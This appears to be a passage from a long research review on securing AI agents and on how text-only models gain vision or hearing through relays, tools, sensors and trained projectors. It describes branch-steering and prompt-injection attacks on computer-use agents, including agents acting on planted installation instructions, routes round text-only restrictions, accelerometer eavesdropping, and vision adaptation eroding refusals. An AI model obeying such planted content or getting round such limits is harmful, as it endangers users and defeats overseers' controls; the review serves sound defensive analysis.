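In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their planning model writes a complete program before it sees the screen, with branches for the situations it expects. As the program runs, a separate vision model describes the screen and finds what to click. Another isolated model answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and each answer selects a branch.

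An advertisement that imitates a cookie banner can make this program take its branch for dismissing banners, even though the advertisement cannot add a step to the program. The program then clicks on the advertisement, which opens the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the isolated planner protects against such attacks. Across 74 test configurations, attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time against the isolated planner and 90.5% against an ordinary agent. The two agents used different models, so the small gap does not precisely measure the benefit of isolation. Still, keeping instructions away from the planner does not stop an attacker who only needs the agent to observe something false.

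Zingrillo and colleagues' own system, COBRA, adds limits to each branch before the program starts. The limits can specify which websites the agent may contact, which operations it may perform there and which values it may send. For example, a branch for posting a comment could not add a new access key to the user's account. COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in the benchmark, and its success rate on ordinary tasks was 97% of the isolated planner's.

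The limits work best when the important value comes from the user. In 20 of 22 cases where a request referred to a "saved delivery address" that an attacker could have changed on the website, COBRA asked the user for the address instead of relying on the page. Values that the user doesn't supply are harder to check. If a shop's checkout request contains only item numbers, COBRA has to read the total price from the screen, where an advertisement could show a false one.

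### Tasks that do not fit into fields

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* calls a task data-independent if the same actions and final response solve it whatever the data contain. Forwarding an email to an accountant is data-independent because the agent can do it without reading the email, but doing whatever the accountant asks in a reply is not. Typed fields help with tasks between these extremes, where the agent needs some facts from the data and the designer can list the possible answers in advance.

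A summary needs free text, but the agent may not need to act on that text. The quarantined model can write the summary, and the software can show it to the user without passing it to the privileged model. A planted instruction could still make the summary misleading, but it could not make the agent send an email.

Many computer tasks are difficult because the planner cannot predict what will appear on the screen. Foerster and colleagues' design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard set of computer tasks. In Zingrillo and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of 361 tasks as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA. The size of the loss depends on the models, and a small vision model did better with a stronger model planning for it (36.8%) than alone (23.5%).

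Fields are least useful when the user wants the agent to follow a stranger's instructions, as in the software installation tasks Liao and colleagues used. The genuine steps and the harmful ones are both commands in free text. A designer could list the permitted commands for one program, but not for every program a user might install.

For such tasks, limiting the agent's actions may work better than limiting its inputs. Liao and colleagues also tested agents that were meant to find the relevant information and leave the user to carry out the steps. The average attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 0% for the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only from 66.8% to 37.0% for GPT-4o, which often acted on the planted instructions anyway.

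## Can a text-only system regain sight and hearing through tools?

A text-only model can recover much of what it would have learned from an image or a recording if a relay, such as a captioning model, a text extractor, a speech recogniser or a person, puts the contents into words. Developers who convert images to text as a defence build such a relay on purpose. The same relay is a problem for anyone who relies on a text-only model to limit what a system can do, because it can restore the missing sense without changing the model.

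### From one description to a series of requests

The simplest relay is a paragraph in a prompt. A baseline prompt in *Latent-Lens* (2026) gives a text-only model a note that a vision model looked at an image, followed by that model's response and then the question. A person can also describe the image. *Lost in Perception* (2026) gives models human-written captions instead of images to test how well they could solve physics and geometry problems if they made no perception errors.

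A single description leaves out whatever its writer thought unimportant, such as a ring of mould in the neck of a laboratory flask. A model that could request more detail about the neck might still learn about the mould.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SeeingEye*, built a relay that allows such requests. It pairs a "translator", a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, with a "reasoner", a text-only model with 8 billion:

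1. The translator receives the image and the question and writes down what it observes. It can use tools, for example to extract text or crop the picture.
2. It adds each finding to a structured record, which contains a description of the image and a rating of how complete that description is. It stops when its confidence passes a set threshold, or after three steps.
3. The reasoner receives the question and the record, but not the image. It can run code or search the web, and it answers if it is confident enough.
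4. If it isn't, it can write a request that specifies the missing visual information. The translator then goes back to the image with that request. After three rounds, the reasoner has to answer.

In one example, the question was about an animal in a poster, but the translator's first description of the picture mentioned only a church building. The translator then divided the picture into a four-by-four grid, selected the part with the poster and described it separately. The new description mentioned a person holding a dove, so the reasoner could answer without requesting anything more.

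The reasoner's requests appear to help a good deal. On MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with pictures, the system scored 34.21% when the reasoner could make no requests, 36.84% when it could make one and 44.62% when it could make two. (Zhang and colleagues label these as results for the version of the test that puts the question inside the image, but the last figure matches their main result for the standard version.)

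The main results compare the pair with vision-language models from the same family as the translator:

| Benchmark | 3B vision model alone | 32B vision model alone | 3B translator with 8B text-only reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (college-level exam questions) | 48.33% | 51.56% | 60.78% |
| MMMU-Pro, standard version | 25.82% | 32.93% | 44.62% |
| MMMU-Pro, question inside the image | 24.61% | 28.77% | 33.33% |
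| OCRBench v2 (reading text in images) | 33.33% | 33.49% | 33.99% |
| MIA-Bench (complex instructions about images) | 76.90% | 89.60% | 84.10% |

The win over the 32B model on MMMU is doubtful. In a separate cost comparison, Zhang and colleagues report a score of 60.67% for that model's best of three runs, which is practically a tie. Other researchers have measured it at 69.0% on MMMU. The gain over the 3B model alone is more convincing, at 12 percentage points on MMMU. However, Zhang and colleagues report no blind control for the reasoner, so some of its correct answers may have come from the wording of the questions.

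The pair gained almost nothing on OCRBench v2, where the hard part is reading the image rather than reasoning about it. It scored lower than the 32B model on MIA-Bench, possibly because the instructions involve several parts of an image at once and the record has to cover all of them.

### Which tasks lose most

Some of the researchers who developed ECSO, the defence in which a model answers again from a caption, later used captions to make models more capable. In *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a vision model by rewarding it whenever a text-only reasoner got the right answer from its caption. The vision model started solving the problems itself instead of describing the pictures, so they added a penalty for correct answers that came without a real caption.

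Pairing a 3B vision model with an 8B text-only reasoner raised the average score across seven reasoning benchmarks from 34.6% to 49.2%. With a 32B vision model, the average rose only from 52.2% to 55.9%, and the MMMU score fell from 69.0% to 67.8%. These figures somewhat overstate the text-only reasoner's contribution, because the vision model also passes along its own tentative solution.

After this training, the captioner can work with a new reasoner straight away. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept an 8B text-only reasoner and replaced the captioner instead. The reasoner's accuracy rose from 66.1% with captions from a 3B model to 70.4% with a 7B model, 75.1% with a 32B model and 75.3% with a 72B model. A text-only model can therefore get better at visual tasks after its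 release if someone else publishes a better captioner.

For a comparison of tasks, the most useful results come from Lei, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MetaCaptioner*. They tested an 8B vision-language model on images and videos directly, then gave its captions to two text-only reasoners:

| Benchmark | Image or video given directly | Captions, 7B reasoner | Captions, 32B reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
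| Video-MME (videos) | 64.2% | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 76.6% | 49.0% | 57.0% |
| MathVision (maths with figures) | 52.6% | 37.2% | 38.5% |
| MathVista (maths with figures) | 75.8% | 61.5% | 65.1% |
| MMMU (college-level exam questions) | 69.5% | 54.8% | 66.8% |

The reasoners differ from the language model inside the captioner, so the gaps do not measure the effect of captions alone. But the 32B reasoner did worse than the model that received the images on all of these tests, despite being about four times its size.

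Accuracy fell by far the most on video. Video-MME questions have four options, so 27% is hardly better than guessing. Captions from GPT-4.1 gave a similar result (26.8%), which suggests that a weak captioner is not the only problem. A general description of a video cannot mention every event that a question might concern, and an infographic can contain dozens of labels and figures. MMMU questions depend more on knowledge, and the larger reasoner recovered most of the loss. A relay that accepts requests might do better on video, but Zhang and colleagues tested SeeingEye only on still images.

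A relay may lose nothing if its designer knows the questions in advance. Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Free the Language Model From the Vision Encoder*, used pictures from a robot's camera on a university campus. Their software detects objects, estimates their distances and writes a short text giving, for example, the nearest object of each type and its distance range ("under 5 m", "5 to 15 m" or "over 15 m"). A 7B text-only model answered 78.9% of multiple-choice questions correctly from this text, while a vision-language model with a language model of the same size answered 74.6% from the picture. In a blind control, the text-only model scored 40.9%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

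The text-only model had an advantage because Xu and Sankar had trained the object detectors on similar scenes but had not trained the vision-language model. When both language models received the same training for the task, their accuracy was nearly equal, at 84.0% for text and 84.4% for images. The format of the text also affected accuracy. In an earlier test with perfect information about the objects, accuracy was 95.5% with the purpose-built text and 80.4% with a prose caption.

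Much of this purpose-built text would fit into typed fields, such as the type of object, one of three directions and one of three distances. A designer can therefore limit a system to a few fields and still let it perceive what it needs for one task. The fields do not help with questions they were not designed to answer.

### Vision services for text-only models

Companies now offer relays as an ordinary product feature. Alibaba Cloud's *Add visual understanding capabilities* (2026) explains how subscribers to its coding plan can use images with text-only models such as MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5, a predecessor of GLM-5.2. The user adds a text file, called a skill, to a coding agent such as Claude Code. The file contains little more than a name, a description and an instruction to use Qwen3.5-Plus, which accepts images. When the user then switches to GLM-5 and asks it to describe a picture, Qwen3.5-Plus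 processes the picture and GLM-5 works from the result.

The skill takes a few minutes to set up and uses the subscriber's existing allowance. It doesn't require retraining GLM-5 or access to its weights, whereas adding vision to the model itself would require training a projector.

Alibaba Cloud also describes a restriction that exists only in a settings file. Qwen3.5-Plus can process images, but the coding agent OpenCode does not enable this by default. The user enables it by adding "image" to the model's list of permitted inputs.

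Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, offers a similar service called *Vision MCP Server*. It gives coding agents tools that describe images, copy text from screenshots, interpret charts and analyse short videos. In most agents, pasting a picture into the conversation bypasses the server, because the agent sends the picture directly to the model. Z.ai recommends saving the picture in a folder and giving the agent the file name. An inspector who only tried pasting an image into the chat could wrongly conclude that the system had no access to images.

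Software can also choose the relay automatically. Docs.rs' *collet 0.1.1* documents a coding agent that sends attached images to the model if the model accepts them. Otherwise, the agent looks for a captioning service, then for a text extractor on the user's computer. If it finds neither, it sends only the file's metadata. The person attaching the image may not know which of these happened.

Access to a vision service does not guarantee that a model will use it well. To compare with SeeingEye, Zhang and colleagues ran the same 8B text-only model in a general agent program, where it could call a vision-language model as one of its tools. This setup scored 50.67% on MMMU, 10 points less than SeeingEye, and only 18.18% on the standard version of MMMU-Pro. These results show how much the design of the exchange between the two models matters, but the text-only model was small, and a more capable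 one would probably ask better questions.

### Examining an image with code

An agent that can run programs may not need a vision service, because a program can analyse the numbers in an image file and print the result as text. In *PyVision* (2025), a model writes a few lines of code that run a text-extraction library on an image and print the words it contains. That model accepts images, but the code would print the same words for a model that did not.

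A program can extract measurements from a picture as well as text. The tools in *Beyond Task Success* (2026) measure distances, angles and areas in a picture, sample its colours at up to 50 points, locate and count objects, and recover the values in a chart. An agent could use such measurements, for example, to check whether a crack has grown between two photographs without receiving either of them. A program can also transcribe speech from sound files if the computer has a speech recogniser.

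A text-only agent's ability to interpret images or audio depends on the software it can reach. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) records an agent trying to read a picture of a receipt from the command line. It obtained the picture's dimensions but no words, because the text-extraction library wasn't installed. The agent then tried to open the picture on the screen, where it could use its image input. A text-only agent could not have viewed the picture on the screen, though it might have downloaded the missing library if it had internet access and permission to install software.

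### Scenes written as numbers

Text can also convey information about a scene that nobody has described. *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (2026) explains how researchers write wearable sensor readings as text and put them directly into a language model's prompt. A filter that blocks images and audio would let these readings through, and an input field restricted to numbers would accept them one at a time.

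Language models can recognise some everyday activities from sensor readings. *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (2025) describes earlier work, HARGPT, in which models identified activities such as walking, cycling and sleeping from raw motion data without being trained for the task. The models did better than conventional classifiers on unfamiliar data. According to *CSI-Agent* (2026), a system called Wi-Chat does something similar with Wi-Fi signals, using a prompt that includes knowledge of the relevant physics.

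Finer distinctions are much harder. *Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for IMU-based Fine-grained Human Activity Understanding* (2025) reports a test in which models had to identify handwritten capital letters from accelerometer readings. Without examples, GPT-4o got 4.2% right and DeepSeek-R1 got 3.1%, while random guessing would get 3.8%. With labelled examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 reached 59.6% on writing recorded in two dimensions.

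Radar data gave a similar pattern. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Understand mmWave Data?*, used recordings from millimetre-wave radar, which detects people by the radio waves they reflect. They wrote each detected point as five numbers: its three coordinates, its speed towards or away from the radar, and the strength of the reflection. GPT-5 correctly answered 26.6% of multiple-choice questions about people's movements, and 38.4% when the prompt included worked examples and told it to reason step by step.

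In one task, GPT-4o was asked whether a person had moved to a different place. At first it nearly always answered "move", so it was right in 92% of the cases where the person had moved and 4% of those where the person had stayed put. The average is 48%, no better than chance. With examples and step-by-step reasoning, the two figures were 72.8% and 68.0%, so the model was then getting information from the numbers in its input.

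Structured preprocessing improved language models' results by 49.4% across five sensing tasks, according to a study cited in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026). An agent that can run code could do some of this preprocessing itself, but the same paper cites another study in which human experts outperformed language models by over 60% on complex signal-processing tasks.

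A trained encoder can interpret sensor data for a language model that can't do so itself. In *SetCon* (2026), a language model that received motion data through such an encoder identified people's activities with an average accuracy of 59.2%, compared with 5.6% without the motion data. A text-only restriction could exclude the encoder because it is an extra component, but raw readings can be entered as ordinary text.

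Numbers are currently a poor substitute for a camera unless the model has examples or help from other software. The rate of the readings also matters, because a motion sensor that reports hundreds of numbers a second can convey part of a conversation, while a laboratory form that accepts one temperature an hour cannot.

### Speech from a motion sensor

Sound makes nearby objects vibrate, and a system without a microphone may still detect those vibrations through another sensor. Ji, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *From Profiling to Parameterization*, tried to recover speech from a phone's accelerometer, which normally detects movement and tilt. A voice played through the phone's loudspeaker shakes the phone's body slightly, and the accelerometer picks up the shaking. Android lets ordinary apps use this sensor without asking the user for permission.

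Ji and colleagues tested six phones, whose sensors took between about 400 and 500 readings a second. At 500 readings a second, a sensor can directly represent vibrations only up to 250 hertz, which excludes many of the sounds that distinguish one word from another. Faster vibrations still appear in the readings, but as slower ones. The researchers simulated this distortion for many imaginary phones, trained a speech recogniser on the simulated data and tested it on the real phones with 1,355 spoken sentences.

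They measured word accuracy as

1 − (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of wrong, missing and extra words, and N is the number of words actually spoken. With the phone on a desk at full volume, the average was 46.3%, ranging from 24.2% on a Pixel 9 to 67.7% on a Mi 11 Youth. Holding the phone in the hand lowered the average to 41.5%. Halving the volume with the phone on the desk lowered it to 11.2%, so the method works much better on a loud speakerphone call than on a quiet one.

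A language model contributed to these results even though it received only text. The recogniser produced strings of letters with many errors, and the language model corrected the spelling and restored the spaces between words. This raised average word accuracy from 38.1% to 46.3% but lowered the share of correct characters from 65.5% to 63.1%. The language model replaced unclear fragments with plausible words, which made the transcript more useful overall but sometimes less faithful to what the recogniser had detected.

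The experiment covers only speech from the phone's own loudspeaker, such as the other person's voice on a call, not people talking in the room. Other sensors can pick up live speech. Motion sensors in earphones can detect the wearer's voice, and *A Survey of Earable Technology* (2025) describes research that inferred speech, identity and gender from them even at 200 readings a second. *Who Speaks What from Afar* (2025) uses radar to detect the tiny vibrations that a conversation causes in nearby objects, so the eavesdropper needs no access to anyone's phone. The radar takes about 10,000 readings a second, enough to represent vibrations up to 5,000 hertz directly. *Your Camera Can Hear You* (2026) describes eavesdropping through the metadata of an Android camera.

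Other sensors can also substitute for sight. Shin and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered questions about people's movements better from camera images than from radar in clear conditions, about equally well from either in rain and smoke, and better from radar in darkness or when something blocked the view. Radar does not show faces, so replacing a camera with it would partly protect people's identities but still let a system follow what they do.

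These studies show that a developer cannot rule out a system picking up sound just by checking that it has no microphone. However, they involve specially built recognisers or carefully prepared data, so they don't show that an ordinary chatbot with access to a phone's motion sensor would overhear calls.

### Every route has to be restricted

Restricting one model's inputs limits what the whole system can perceive only if the restriction covers every route by which information about the scene can reach that model. To find these routes, a developer can diagram everything in the laboratory that perceives the bench, including cameras, other sensors and the student, and draw an arrow from each component to any other it can send information to. If any chain of arrows leads from the bench to the text-only model, the model can learn something about the bench.

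An assistant that learned nothing about the bench would be of little use, so the developer will usually want to limit the amount of information instead of blocking it completely. Suppose the developer picks a set of arrows such that every chain from the bench to the model includes at least one of them, and arrow i can carry at most cᵢ bits during a task. If S is the state of the bench and Y is everything the model receives, then

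I(S; Y) ≤ c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

This follows from the data processing inequality. Y can depend on the bench only through the messages on those arrows, so Y cannot contain more information about the bench than the messages do, and the messages cannot contain more bits than the arrows can carry. The bound assumes that the model has no other information about the bench, for example from earlier tasks.

A form with a single menu of three options carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Suppose the model behind the form can also call a vision service three times and receive 200 tokens of English each time. By the earlier estimate of 800 bits for 200 tokens, the total becomes

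1.6 + 3 × 800 ≈ 2,400 bits

Shortening the menu would then have almost no effect. Each further request adds 800 bits, so SeeingEye can get much more information from an image through repeated requests than a single caption can provide.

A developer cannot stop users from describing what they see, since an assistant has to receive questions from someone. But a user who types 40 words a minute enters only about 200 letters in that time, or roughly 200 bits at one bit per letter. That is enough to describe a flask but too little to steer a drone through a crowd, so a user's typing cannot replace live video in fast physical tasks.

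Tools that users add are harder to control than the developer's own. A safety case might correctly claim that GLM-5 "processes text only", but a subscriber who uses Alibaba Cloud's skill has a system that processes pictures. If an employer chose a text-only assistant to keep AI away from photographs of staff, one employee with the skill could defeat that aim, because the skill would send the whole photograph to Qwen3.5-Plus. To prevent this, the employer would have to control which tools and services the agent can use, which files it can open and what software it can install.

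A developer can look for forgotten routes by testing the system with all its tools switched on. The developer could put a different six-digit random number in a picture, a sound recording and each sensor's surroundings, then ask the system for the numbers. The system would have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing each number, so a correct answer would almost certainly mean that a route was open. A wrong answer would be weaker evidence that the route was closed, since the system might have missed a route that a more persistent agent would find. The developer would also have to repeat the test whenever anyone added a tool.

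## Can vision be added to a text-only model whose weights are public?

Anyone with a text-only model's weights and enough computing power can give it a partial ability to interpret images by training a small extra component, without changing the model. In the best-documented case, GLM-5.2 with the added component can answer many questions about single pictures that it would otherwise get wrong, but it gains little from being given several pictures at once. The component passes the image to the model as lists of numbers, so it can convey details that a captioning relay would leave out.

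### Training only the projector

The method connects an encoder to the language model through a projector, as in an ordinary vision-language model, but trains only the projector. The encoder and the language model stay frozen, which means that training leaves their weights unchanged. Training uses N examples, each with an image x, a question q and a correct answer a, and minimises the loss

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | xᵢ, qᵢ)

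where p is the probability that the system gives to the correct answer and θ stands for the projector's weights. The loss falls as the system gives the correct answers higher probabilities. To reduce it, the training software has to work out how a small change in the projector's output would affect the answer, which means tracing the calculation back through the language model. The trainer therefore needs the language model's weights, even though training never alters them.

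Researchers have used this approach for years, with modest results. Two early systems, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, scored 34.0% and 27.6% on MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions with pictures. The usual explanation was that the projector was too small. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues later tried the approach with much larger language models.

### How GLM-5.2 was given vision

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues took the encoder from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and trained a projector to connect it to GLM-5.2. The projector has about 0.007% as many parameters as GLM-5.2.

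The team started from Kimi's own projector, which produces output for Kimi's language model, and adapted it to the new one. They used the tokens the two language models share to find the linear formula that best converts one model's embeddings into the other's. The formula fitted poorly (for the Qwen3 models they also tested, at least 77% of the squared error remained), but it gave training a rough starting point. This step may not be essential, because in an earlier run by the same team, described in Baseten's *GLM 5.2 With Vision*, the projector started from random weights and still learned to connect the two models.

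In the first stage of training, the projector learned from 131,072 conversations about images from 13 public sources. Another model, Kimi K3, wrote the questions and answers. Because the answers contained no reasoning, GLM-5.2 wrote no reasoning in its first 2,048 practice answers after this stage in the earlier run.

The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues turned 16,384 competition-style maths problems into pictures of text. The typed prompt only asked the model to solve the problem in the image, so the model had to read the problem from the picture. This stage restored the model's reasoning, again by changing only the projector.

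In the Qwen3 runs, the loss stayed on a plateau for hundreds of steps and then fell sharply, in one case from 0.75 to 0.50 in 27 steps. Someone who stopped training during the plateau could wrongly conclude that the model could not learn to see. *fable-glm-vision*, an independent attempt to make GLM-5.2 click on the right part of a screenshot, had not reached a similar drop after about 800 steps.

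### How much of the score comes from the images?

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues added vision to two large text-only models, GLM-5.2 and Nemotron-3-Ultra, and ran each test with the images and then as a blind control. The tests included MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, and BLINK, which covers basic perception, such as judging which of two points is closer to the camera.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | GLM-5.2, blind | GLM-5.2, with images | Nemotron, blind | Nemotron, with images |
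|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4% | 63.6% | 71.4% | 60.9% | 67.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2% | 42.3% | 56.8% | 39.7% | 56.9% |
| BLINK, one image | 41.9% | 41.7% | 50.9% | 41.2% | 56.6% |
| BLINK, several images | 37.1% | 37.8% | 39.6% | 38.1% | 46.9% |

GLM-5.2 scored 63.6% on MMMU without seeing the images, so it could answer most of the questions from their wording and its general knowledge. Adding the images raised its score by only 7.8 percentage points. On single-image BLINK, its score without the images was no better than guessing, so the 9.2-point gain from adding them is clearer evidence of perception.

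A model can answer some questions on a vision benchmark from knowledge alone, so its score is easy to misread without a control test that withholds the images. *GLM-5.2-VL (vLLM edition)*, an independent project that connected GLM-5.2 to a different encoder, reports 52.0% on MMMU. That score looks respectable next to those of the early systems, but it is lower than the score Lee, O'Neill and colleagues measured for GLM-5.2 with no images. The 52.0% alone is therefore not evidence that the model can see. The two tests used different settings and numbers of questions, so the comparison doesn't prove that adding images made the model worse.

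The images helped most where they contained information that the question did not repeat. In accounting, where the figures are often in a table, GLM-5.2's score rose from 36.7% to 56.7%. In art it fell from 63.3% to 56.7%, though each subject had so few questions that a small change could be due to chance. On BLINK, images raised accuracy by 24.4 points for questions about the relative positions of objects and by 20.2 points for relative depth. They lowered it by 14.1 points for questions about which surface reflects more light.

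The team then used the same method to add vision to GLM-5.3. Its MMMU-Pro score was 62.89% with images and 41.85% without, a gain of 21 points (95% interval 18.5 to 23.6). Adding moderate noise to the images or changing their brightness or colour made no clear difference to the score. Very heavy noise cut accuracy to about 41%, roughly what the model scored with no image.

The size of the language model seems to matter more than the size of the projector. With the same encoder and training, and a projector of about the same size, MMMU-Pro accuracy rose from 31.9% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 45.3% for the 14-billion one, then levelled off at 43.4% for the 32-billion one. The two largest models did about 12 points better, but their training also differed. If the pattern holds, more capable text-only models are also better candidates for added vision.

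### Why comparing several pictures is harder

Images raised GLM-5.2's score on multi-image BLINK by only 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error. The model had trained only on conversations with one image at a time, and Lee, O'Neill and colleagues conclude that such training does not teach a model to compare images.

Part of the problem was that GLM-5.2 often failed to give a usable answer. With several images, 44.5% of its responses contained no answer that the scoring software could read, compared with 1.7% without images. The software replaced each of these with a random choice. If those choices were right 37.1% of the time, the accuracy of the readable answers was

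(39.6 − 0.445 × 37.1) / 0.555 ≈ 41.6%

That is still only about four points above the blind score, so unreadable answers explain only part of the weakness.

Nemotron-3-Ultra gained 8.8 points on the same questions, although 30% of its responses were unreadable. Training on single images therefore gave at least one model some ability to compare images, so GLM-5.2's near-zero gain doesn't reflect a general limit of the method.

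Further training also helped. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues trained GLM-5.2's projector on 1,000 examples of one task at a time, still without changing the language model, and combined each question's images into one. Accuracy rose from 26.2% to 56.4% at finding the same point in two pictures, and from 57.8% to 84.4% at matching similar pictures. It rose by only 6 points on jigsaw puzzles and 5.8 on counting. After each round of training, average performance on the other BLINK tasks was about the same or better. These tests scored the answer choices directly, which avoided the problem of unreadable responses.

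A developer therefore cannot assume that the weaknesses of the first published projector will last. Someone who needs a particular visual skill may be able to add it with a thousand examples. The results are less informative about open-ended work, such as watching an experiment and commenting on it, because all the benchmarks were multiple choice.

### Hardware and cost

The reported experiments used about 5,860 GPU-hours in total on three kinds of data-centre chip, mostly Nvidia H100s. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $18,000. This covers seven language models, so adding vision to one of them probably cost less. The total excludes preliminary and failed runs, which someone developing a new method would also have to pay for.

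The team has published the resulting model, so others can use it without repeating the training. According to Baseten's *GLM-5.2-Vision (FP8)*, the release contains GLM-5.2's original weights, the encoder and the trained projector, about 757 gigabytes in all, and needs eight data-centre GPUs. Neither Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, nor Moonshot AI took part.

Others have since made it easier to run. *GLM-5.2-TR3-Vision* combines the projector with a compressed copy of the language model and runs on four workstation graphics cards. Hartford's *GLM-5.2-Vision-GGUF* provides the encoder and projector as a separate file, so someone who already has any compatible compressed copy from the collection can download that file and load the two together.

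Few people seem to have used the original release so far, since its page listed 24 downloads in the previous month. In the Nvidia forum post *GLM 5.2 with vision!*, CosmicRaisins reported adapting it to run on four small desktop machines but had tried it only on simple text reading and classification.

### Other kinds of input, with little data

Photographs with captions are plentiful, but an organisation might have only a few dozen labelled examples from an unusual sensor. İnce, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient Integration of New Modalities into Large Language Models*, developed a method for such cases and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model with public weights:

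1. They trained one shared projector on images, audio and video.
2. They trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to look at a few examples of a kind of input and generate suitable adjustments to the shared projector.
3. For a new kind of input, the hypernetwork generated the adjustments, and the researchers fine-tuned them on the same few examples.

The tests covered satellite photographs, pictures of galaxies, motion-sensor readings and molecules. The method could produce a working projector from as few as 32 examples. In the comparison the paper highlights, a projector trained from scratch needed 64 times as many examples to match it. For molecules, the best alternative method needed 512 examples to match this one's performance with 32.

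All the training ran on a single GPU. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shared projector took about 16 hours and the hypernetwork about four days. Adding a new input with its full dataset then took:

| New input | The hypernetwork method | A projector trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Motion-sensor readings | 1 hour 6 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Satellite photographs | 1 hour 19 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Pictures of galaxies | 5 hours 23 minutes | 4 hours 48 minutes |
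| Molecules | 32 hours | 37 hours |

The method needs less data than a simple projector, but the two take about as long to train. The researchers repeated the examples in smaller datasets more often to keep the number of training steps roughly constant, so using less data would not save much time.

A projector trained on only 32 examples may still work poorly. İnce and colleagues scored the model's descriptions mainly by how many words and phrases they shared with reference descriptions. On one such measure, BLEU (0 to 100), a smaller Llama model scored 4.0 on motion data with 32 examples and 9.7 with the full dataset. The method also needs an existing encoder for the new input. Training one can take a large amount of raw data, though the data needs no descriptions.

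*Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary image projectors also need less data than developers usually give them. Using 10% to 20% of a standard set of 558,000 captioned images brought most of the benefit. The researchers also calculated a projector directly from statistics about the encoder's output and the language model's embeddings, with no captions or training. In seven combinations of encoder and language model, it reached 96% to 106% of the usual score.

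That result doesn't show that a frozen model can interpret images through an untrained projector. After setting up each projector, Gröger and colleagues trained it and the language model together on 665,000 further examples. Even systems that started with a random projector then reached 82% to 100% of the usual score, so most of their performance came from the later training. Someone with public weights can also do this training, but it changes the language model and costs more than training a projector alone.

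### What a text-only model already knows about the visible world

A small projector may be enough partly because the language model has already learned a great deal from text about how things look. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) cites work in which language models produced synthetic images good enough to train an ordinary vision system that worked on real photographs. One explanation is that text and images are both partial records of the same world, so a model can learn some of its structure from either.

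The study also proposes preparing a language model for vision by training it on a mix of text that involves reasoning and text that describes what things look like. A developer who wanted to make vision harder to add could try leaving out the visual descriptions, but the model would also lose ordinary knowledge that users of a text-only model need.

The encoder also contributes a lot. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 a photograph of a dog on grass and estimated how each internal state affected the model's final choice of words. This method let them identify the dog in the model's early layers. A simple classifier could also separate objects from their backgrounds using the projector's output alone, and adding information from all 78 layers of the language model barely improved it. So the encoder and projector already supply concepts such as "dog", and the language model connects them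 to words and to the rest of its information about dogs.

The combined model can do things that the projector's training never covered. Baseten reports that in the earlier run, GLM-5.2 correctly named Stephen Hawking in a picture 26% of the time, although his name appeared nowhere in the projector's training data. Its other common answers were Albert Einstein, Richard Feynman and Oppenheimer. This is a single example, but it suggests that adding vision could let a text-only model name well-known people without being trained to do so.

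### What happens to refusals?

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues did not measure refusals, and no one has published a test of how adding only a projector changes them. When a user sends GLM-5.2 only text, the projector does nothing and the model's weights are unchanged, so its refusals should be the same as before. It is unknown how the model behaves when an image is present.

The closest measurements come from systems whose language models also changed during training. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) added vision to LLaMA-2 Chat 7B after filtering harmful material out of the training data. The attack success rate for typed requests rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, and the new system gave harmful answers to 96.2% of harmful requests that came with images. Its refusal rate for harmless requests that sounded risky also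 fell, from 68.0% to 19.6%, so part of the change was a general drop in refusing. Its average score on tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 51.4%.

Lee, Kim and colleagues found that freezing nine language-model layers that earlier research had linked to safety lowered the attack success rate for typed requests from 58.6% with full training to 41.3%. With images, the rate fell only from 97.3% to 91.5%. Freezing the whole model would protect its refusals of typed requests, but the small improvement with images gives little reason to expect the same protection when a request includes one.

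*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that refusals learned for harmful text did not transfer well to harmful images, and attributed this to a mismatch between the model's internal representations of the two. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that training on harmless recordings weakened refusals in three kinds of audio model, even though the models could still detect harmful content. A safety instruction in the prompt reduced successful attacks to nearly zero.

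A projector can also change how a frozen model behaves. GLM-5.2 stopped reasoning about images after the first stage of projector training, although its own weights had not changed. A projector could plausibly also make a model refuse more or less often. Even the presence of an image may matter, since Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that a blank image made some models stricter and others less strict.

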